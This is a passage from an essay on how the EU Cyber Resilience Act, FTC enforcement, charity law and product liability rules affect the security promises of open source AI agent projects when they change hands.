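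The Act requires a manufacturer to check the components it uses, tell their maintainers about any flaws it finds, and repair its own product, so Birch can't blame Hana for an unfixed flaw. If Birch writes a patch for Hana's code, it must share the patch with her. This duty could help the many forks that go unpatched for lack of labour. But Hana doesn't have to accept Birch's patch, and other users of her fork benefit only if she does.

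Giving a project to a foundation can also increase its legal duties. If the Act had been fully in force when OpenClaw was one man's unpaid hobby, he would probably have had no duties under it. A foundation that took it over would probably be a legal steward and need a security policy. By contrast, when a company that sells a product gives it away, new users lose the protection of a manufacturer unless they get the software from another firm that sells it.

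### Why American cases about privacy promises only go so far

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It has argued that, under Section 5, a company's privacy promises still apply after a sale.

Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' personal information. When it failed in 2000, it put its customer list up for sale, and the FTC sued. Their settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the list only as part of the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that would keep the privacy promise. The buyer could apply a different policy to the existing data only with the customers' consent. But several states objected that this was too lenient, the bankruptcy court didn't approve the sale terms, and in 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid to have the list destroyed. No buyer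 ever had to keep Toysmart's promise, although the case is famous for holding a buyer to it.

The FTC made the same argument when Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014. In a letter to both companies, Jessica Rich, the head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises after the purchase. The companies would need users' clear consent before using previously collected data in ways that broke those promises. For data collected later, she recommended letting users opt out, or at least telling them they could stop using the service. WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it would share some user data with Facebook, and let existing users opt out of some uses for a limited time. Privacy groups complained to the FTC, which doesn't appear to have brought a case over the change.

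This reasoning applies less well to security promises. A privacy promise protects data that the customer has already handed over, so a buyer who breaks it changes the terms of a completed exchange. A promise to fix flaws covers future work, and a new steward can announce that it will do less. Under the approach in the WhatsApp letter, clear notice of the change might well be enough.

An automatic update to an agent already on someone's machine is more like a buyer finding a new use for old data. The user gave the agent access to their email and passwords when it still asked before acting. If a new owner quietly removed the prompt, the user could argue that the owner, like that buyer, had changed the terms on which they granted access. The FTC might accept this argument against a company, especially if the old documentation still mentioned the prompt, but it doesn't seem to have tried it in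 an open source case.

The FTC's authority extends to free software. Oracle acquired Java, which was free to download, when it bought Sun Microsystems in 2010. In 2015, the FTC charged that Oracle had told consumers that updating Java would keep their computers secure, although for years the updates left some older, vulnerable versions in place. Oracle settled, and had to warn users and help them remove the old versions. This is the closest precedent for a project that changes hands, but the FTC relied on what Oracle itself had told users, not on Sun's promises. A new steward that leaves an old security policy online under its own name could likewise be treated as making the promise itself. The easiest way to avoid that risk is to delete the policy, which users are unlikely to want.

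The FTC also has limited power over non-profits. The FTC Act covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, so most charities fall outside it, but it may cover a trade association. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the agency could act against a non-profit association that brought substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. The Linux Foundation is a trade association in tax law and has many corporate members, so the FTC would have a better argument for authority over it than over a charity such as the Apache Software Foundation. The FTC still has authority over companies that make promises about a donated project.

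An FTC order can bind later owners, since these orders normally name the company's "successors and assigns" and last for 20 years. If Alder had deceived users about its agent and accepted such an order, a company that took over its business might have to follow it. Such an order is stronger than any charter or security policy described so far, but the FTC issues one only after a violation.

### What charity law protects

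A non-profit with 501(c)(3) status must use its assets for charitable purposes and pass them on for similar purposes if it closes. The state attorney general can sue if the directors misuse the assets. If the OpenClaw Foundation sold the project's name to a director's friend for a dollar, the attorney general could try to undo the sale, assuming the foundation owns the name.

A foundation whose charitable purpose is to keep an agent free and open can stop supporting old versions, or ship weaker default settings, without breaching that purpose. A security policy isn't an asset, and answering vulnerability reports isn't automatically a charitable purpose. Directors must take reasonable care in running the charity, but courts usually give them wide discretion over how to spend limited money.

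Founders and donors can make a safety promise harder to abandon by putting it in a document that is hard to change. Founders can include security in the purposes stated in the founding documents, for example "to maintain the agent and protect its users from security flaws". An attorney general could then object if the foundation spent all its money on conferences. A donor could sign a gift agreement that provides $500,000 "only for fixing reported vulnerabilities", and the charity would generally need the donor's consent or a court's approval to spend it on anything else. A company that donates a trademark could require that the name appear only on versions that ask before deleting files.

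OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025 shows that attorneys general will sometimes use this power for safety. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose stated purpose was that advanced AI should benefit humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed its restructuring plan and let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions. The conditions included that the non-profit keep a safety committee that can stop the release of a model, and that directors of the business put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. The attorneys general had leverage because the purpose was already in OpenAI's founding documents, and they had a reason to spend months on the review because the assets were worth billions of dollars. A foundation that merely takes too long to fix flaws is unlikely to get such attention.

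Users normally can't enforce a charity's purposes, and donors can only in some circumstances. The protection also depends on the kind of non-profit. The Linux Foundation is not a 501(c)(3) charity, so users of MCP and goose can't assume these rules protect the projects' names in the same way.

### Could a user sue over a broken security policy?

An American user who wanted damages would first have to show that the policy was a contract. Contracts usually need an exchange, and the user of a free agent has paid nothing. Courts can sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. The strongest claim would rest on a definite promise, such as the six months of security updates for version 1 of MCP's TypeScript library. A company might show that it had stayed on version 1 because of the promise, and that attackers got in through a flaw the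 maintainers had refused to fix in the third month. OpenClaw's early promise to fix issues "quickly" would give a court much less to enforce. In either case the maintainers would point to the licence's no-warranty clause. No court appears to have held an open source project to its security policy.

Suing a later steward is harder still. When two companies merge, the combined company normally inherits their contracts and debts. But someone who acquires only assets, such as a repository and a trademark, usually doesn't inherit the old owner's liabilities unless they agree to. Donations to foundations are normally asset transfers, so any legal duty created by the old promise would stay with the donor, who may no longer be able to publish a fix. The simplest remedy is a clause in the transfer agreement that makes the new steward responsible for the published security commitments and allows users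 to enforce them, though few foundations would sign that without funding for the work.

State consumer protection laws sometimes let individuals sue over false statements, but many require a purchase or a loss of money or property. Someone who paid Birch for its assistant has a much better chance of meeting that requirement than someone who downloaded Hana's fork.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give European users another way to claim compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets people claim from a manufacturer if defective software injures them, damages their property or destroys personal files. A missing security update can count as a defect. The directive excludes open source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so Hana would not be liable under it. It also doesn't compensate for a loss of privacy alone.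 A customer could claim if Birch's assistant wiped their family photographs, but would have to rely on other laws if it sent their tax records to a stranger.

From December 2027, consumer groups can also bring joint actions against "economic operators" that break the Cyber Resilience Act. That term clearly includes manufacturers but probably not legal stewards. The actions would enforce the Act's own requirements, so Alder's seven-day promise would again matter only if an authority or court treated it as evidence of how quickly a fix was possible.

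### Maintainers' objections

The first draft of the Act alarmed open source developers in 2022. According to Fermigier, their main worry was that the term "commercial activity" could turn volunteers into manufacturers. Lawmakers responded by narrowing the term and creating the steward role, and the 2026 guidance confirmed that the Act does not cover individual contributors or projects that earn nothing. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open source projects, now tells maintainers that most volunteer-run projects are not manufacturers.

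The same foundation's more difficult objection, made in a white paper, is that the Act assumes a steward can impose policies on a project, while many foundations leave such decisions to the developers. The Linux Foundation, for example, promised not to dictate MCP's technical direction. The Act partly meets this objection, since it requires a policy to "foster" good practice and allows for each organisation's legal arrangements. But users gain little as a result of that flexibility, because a foundation can satisfy Article 24 with a well-written policy that its projects largely ignore. The authorities also can't fine the foundation.

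In its comments on the draft guidance, CPANSec, a volunteer security group for the Perl programming language's package archive, said that individuals maintain most open source projects and that its own community has no suitable foundation to act as a steward. It expects hobby projects to look for a steward or create one, and it asked whether a non-profit steward could pass money to individual maintainers. This matters because a new steward without money would add paperwork to projects that already have too few people to do the work.

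Lawmakers generally reply that companies that earn money from the software should do the work. The requirement to share patches is meant to send some of that work upstream. The Act also lets the Commission create voluntary security attestations for open source software. These could spare maintainers from answering the same questions from hundreds of companies, but the scheme did not yet exist in September 2026. The indicators in the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* would count how many of the EU's critical dependencies receive active support through an Open Source Maintenance Instrument. Such funding would help an understaffed project more than another duty would.

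Placing the legal duty on commercial suppliers seems right to me in terms of incentives. They can charge more for their products to cover the work, whereas a volunteer can respond only by working more or leaving.

 

*Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, June 2026) reports an OpenSSF warning that 66% of open source practitioners were unaware of the Act's deadline and unready for it. Most of them may have no duties under the Act, but a maintainer who starts charging for an agent, or takes over a project from a company that sold it, needs to know which role they are taking on.
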